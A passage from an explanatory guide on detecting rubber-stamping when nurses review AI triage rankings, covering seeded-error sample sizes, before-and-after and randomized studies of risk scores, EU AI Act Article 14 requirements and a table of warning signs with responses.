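Managers shouldn't use a handful of seeded errors to grade individuals. A nurse who misses two out of ten could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

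### How many seeded cases it takes

To compare miss rates with and without the AI, the ward needs roughly this many seeded cases in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the miss rate without the AI and p₂ is the miss rate with it. The figure 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a rise from 17% to 46%, as in Bono's trial, the formula gives

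7.85 × (0.141 + 0.248) / 0.0841 = 37 cases per group.

The formula assumes that every reading is independent, as when each reviewer sees one seeded case. Ten readings from the same nurse contain less information than one reading from each of ten nurses, because a nurse who copies the AI once will probably do so again. If each nurse reads m cases, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

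where r measures how alike one nurse's readings are, from 0 (no more alike than two nurses' readings) to 1 (always the same). With ten cases per nurse and r = 0.1, the factor is 1.9.

| Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Cases per group, one per reviewer | Cases per group, ten per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 46% | 37 | 70 |
| 17% | 25% | about 400 | about 770 |
| 48% | 54% | about 1,090 | about 2,060 |

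The first row uses the results of Bono's trial for false "not malicious" verdicts, and the last row uses its results for false "malicious" verdicts. The trial had just over 50 analysts in each of its two arms, which was enough to detect the first effect but far too few to detect the last.

The factor applies when different nurses work with and without the AI. If every nurse does both, comparing each nurse with themselves removes much of the variation between nurses, so the ward may need fewer cases. This is one advantage of the four-version test.

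Even so, one ward would take too long to detect small changes. If its nurses review three seeded cases a week and half are urgent patients ranked too low, the ward will collect the 74 such cases it needs for the first row in about a year. The second row needs roughly 800, which would take ten years, so hospitals would have to pool their results. A company whose staff read 50 transcripts a week could add five seeded ones and reach 74 in 15 weeks.

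### Refitting the weights

Every few months, and whenever the AI model changes, the ward should recalculate how much weight nurses give the AI ranking, the baseline and their own first scores. It should also count how often nurses adopt the AI score outright, because average weights can hide this.

Reviewers can reasonably give the AI more weight if it has become more accurate. But if an update has made it worse at judging a particular group of patients, even an unchanged weight may be too high. The ward therefore has to recalculate the deserved weights at the same time, using recent reference scores.

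### TriageGO: before and after

Hospitals more often compare results before and after they introduce a tool. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) makes this comparison for TriageGO, an AI tool, using 174,648 visits to three US emergency departments. After the departments introduced it, the share of critical patients whom nurses triaged as urgent rose from 78.8% to 83.1%.

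*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026), a follow-up on TriageGO's finances, describes how the tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to predict three outcomes: critical care (intensive care or death in the hospital), emergency surgery and admission. TriageGO converts these predictions into a recommended triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and displays it within seconds, with an explanation. The nurse can choose a different level.

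The screen had no deterministic baseline. The Emergency Severity Index, the usual triage scale in US emergency departments, isn't deterministic because it relies heavily on the nurse's intuition. According to ACEP Now (2023), a study of 5.3 million visits found that nurses using this scale put only 66% of patients who needed life-stabilizing treatment in the two most urgent levels.

The improvement with TriageGO may well be real. Judging by the counts in Levin's paper, nurses put 22,769 patients in the two most urgent levels before they had the tool and 22,721 afterwards, so they weren't just calling more people urgent. But other things also changed. The study compared 180 days before with 180 days after at each site. If these periods were back to back, they covered different halves of the year, when different illnesses are common. The departments also introduced the tool during the pandemic,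 between May 2021 and April 2023. Any training that came with it could have improved triage by itself.

Because the start was staggered, a single outside event is less likely to explain the whole change. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the periods, but Levin acknowledges that unmeasured ones may remain. Levin is entitled to royalties from the tool and works for a subsidiary of Danaher, which owns the tool's seller, Radiometer.

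Even if the tool caused the whole improvement, the result wouldn't show how much weight nurses gave it. Of every 1,000 critical patients, nurses triaged 788 as urgent before they had the tool and 831 after, a gain of 43. They could have gained 43 by copying a tool that catches 831. They could also have done so with a better tool that caught 172 of the 212 patients they would have missed, if they accepted a quarter of those corrections and none of its errors. Nurses who copied the tool would need to judge more for themselves, whereas nurses who rejected most of its corrections would need to take more of its advice.

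Comparing nurses who often agree with the tool with those who rarely do wouldn't show whether they still judge independently. Two nurses who never look at the tool can agree with it at different rates because one is more accurate. If one nurse is right about whether a patient is urgent 90% of the time, the other 70% and the tool 85%, and all the errors are unrelated, the first nurse will agree with the tool on 78% of patients and the second on 64%. The nurse who agrees more will also have better results, although the tool influenced neither of them.

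### Randomizing access to a score

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided these problems by randomizing who got a score. They studied a county in Colorado where teams of about six social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical model trained on past cases gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. The model uses the family's history but not the new allegation.

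The first time a household appeared in a report, a computer assigned it to a group with the score or a group without it, and the household stayed in that group for later reports. The teams followed the same steps for both groups and looked up every household in the same tool, which showed no score for the second group. The same teams handled both groups over the same 17 months, so a change of season or staff couldn't explain a difference between them. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports, and the teams consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions where it was available.

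Children in the group with scores had 29% fewer hospitalizations for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with scores later came to less harm, so the teams seem to have chosen better.

They did this without following the score more closely. High-scoring children were no more likely to get an investigation when the team could see their scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them effort on the family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation, which wasn't in the model's data. An agreement rate would not have shown this benefit, because a reviewer can use a score well without agreeing with it more often.

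The same workers handled both groups in the trial, so what they learned from the scores may also have helped families without scores, which would make the measured effect too small. The main hospital results cover only the 3,431 children reported in the first year, a restriction the researchers hadn't planned, though the full sample gave similar results. The teams didn't record a decision before seeing the score, so the trial measures the effect of having the score, not how much weight each team gave it.

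In a second randomized trial, unlike the first, seeing a risk score moved reviewers' decisions toward its ranking, at least for the highest-risk cases. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. A ward can't assume its nurses will respond like either group, but it can use the same design by randomizing patients on admission.

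### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to keep in mind that they may come to trust the output too readily, to interpret it correctly, and to disregard or override it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

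Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't require blind samples or seeded errors. Awareness may be a weak safeguard, given how much deliberate errors lowered the scores of physicians who had taken a course on AI. But the article does require that people can oversee the system effectively, and results from seeded errors would be better evidence of that than a training certificate.

These rules don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I. A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

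Annex III includes emergency triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of AI that prioritizes patients in an emergency department without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis. A tool that does assess or diagnose patients may count as a medical device, and the 2028 date could then apply. It is unclear from this example whether a ranking of patients already on a ward is covered.

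### Warning signs and responses

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies for rubber-stamping, including auditing a sample of agreements, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and keeping workloads low enough for people to think. The table matches these and other responses to the signs a ward might see. The ward should choose its thresholds before the first results arrive, while nobody has a reason to explain those results away.

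| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Nurses agree with the AI more often when they can see its ranking, but not when it is hidden | Ask a clinician who hasn't seen the AI ranking to recheck a random sample of the agreements |
| Nurses miss urgent patients whom the AI ranks too low, but catch stable ones it ranks too high | Hide the AI ranking for more of the low-ranked patients, and schedule time to examine them |
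| Agreement rises on busy shifts | Shorten the queue or add staff before redesigning the screen |
| Nurses become less accurate on patients whose AI ranking is hidden | Check whether these patients have become harder to judge; if not, have nurses judge more cases alone |
| Nurses feel more confident but catch no more seeded errors | Show them their results on the seeded errors |
| Nurses ignore the baseline even where it has been more accurate than the AI | Show how each ranking has performed on that type of case |
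| The AI's errors change after an update, but the nurses' weights don't | Tell nurses which patients the change affects, and repeat the four-version test |
| Nurses catch almost every seeded error but still miss real ones | Replace the seeded cases, which nurses may have learned to recognize |

If nurses still miss most of the urgent patients whom the AI ranks too low, the ward should stop relying on their review to protect those patients. Until nurses do better in a new test, the ward can send a clinician who hasn't seen the AI ranking to every patient above a fixed NEWS2 score and to a random sample of the rest.
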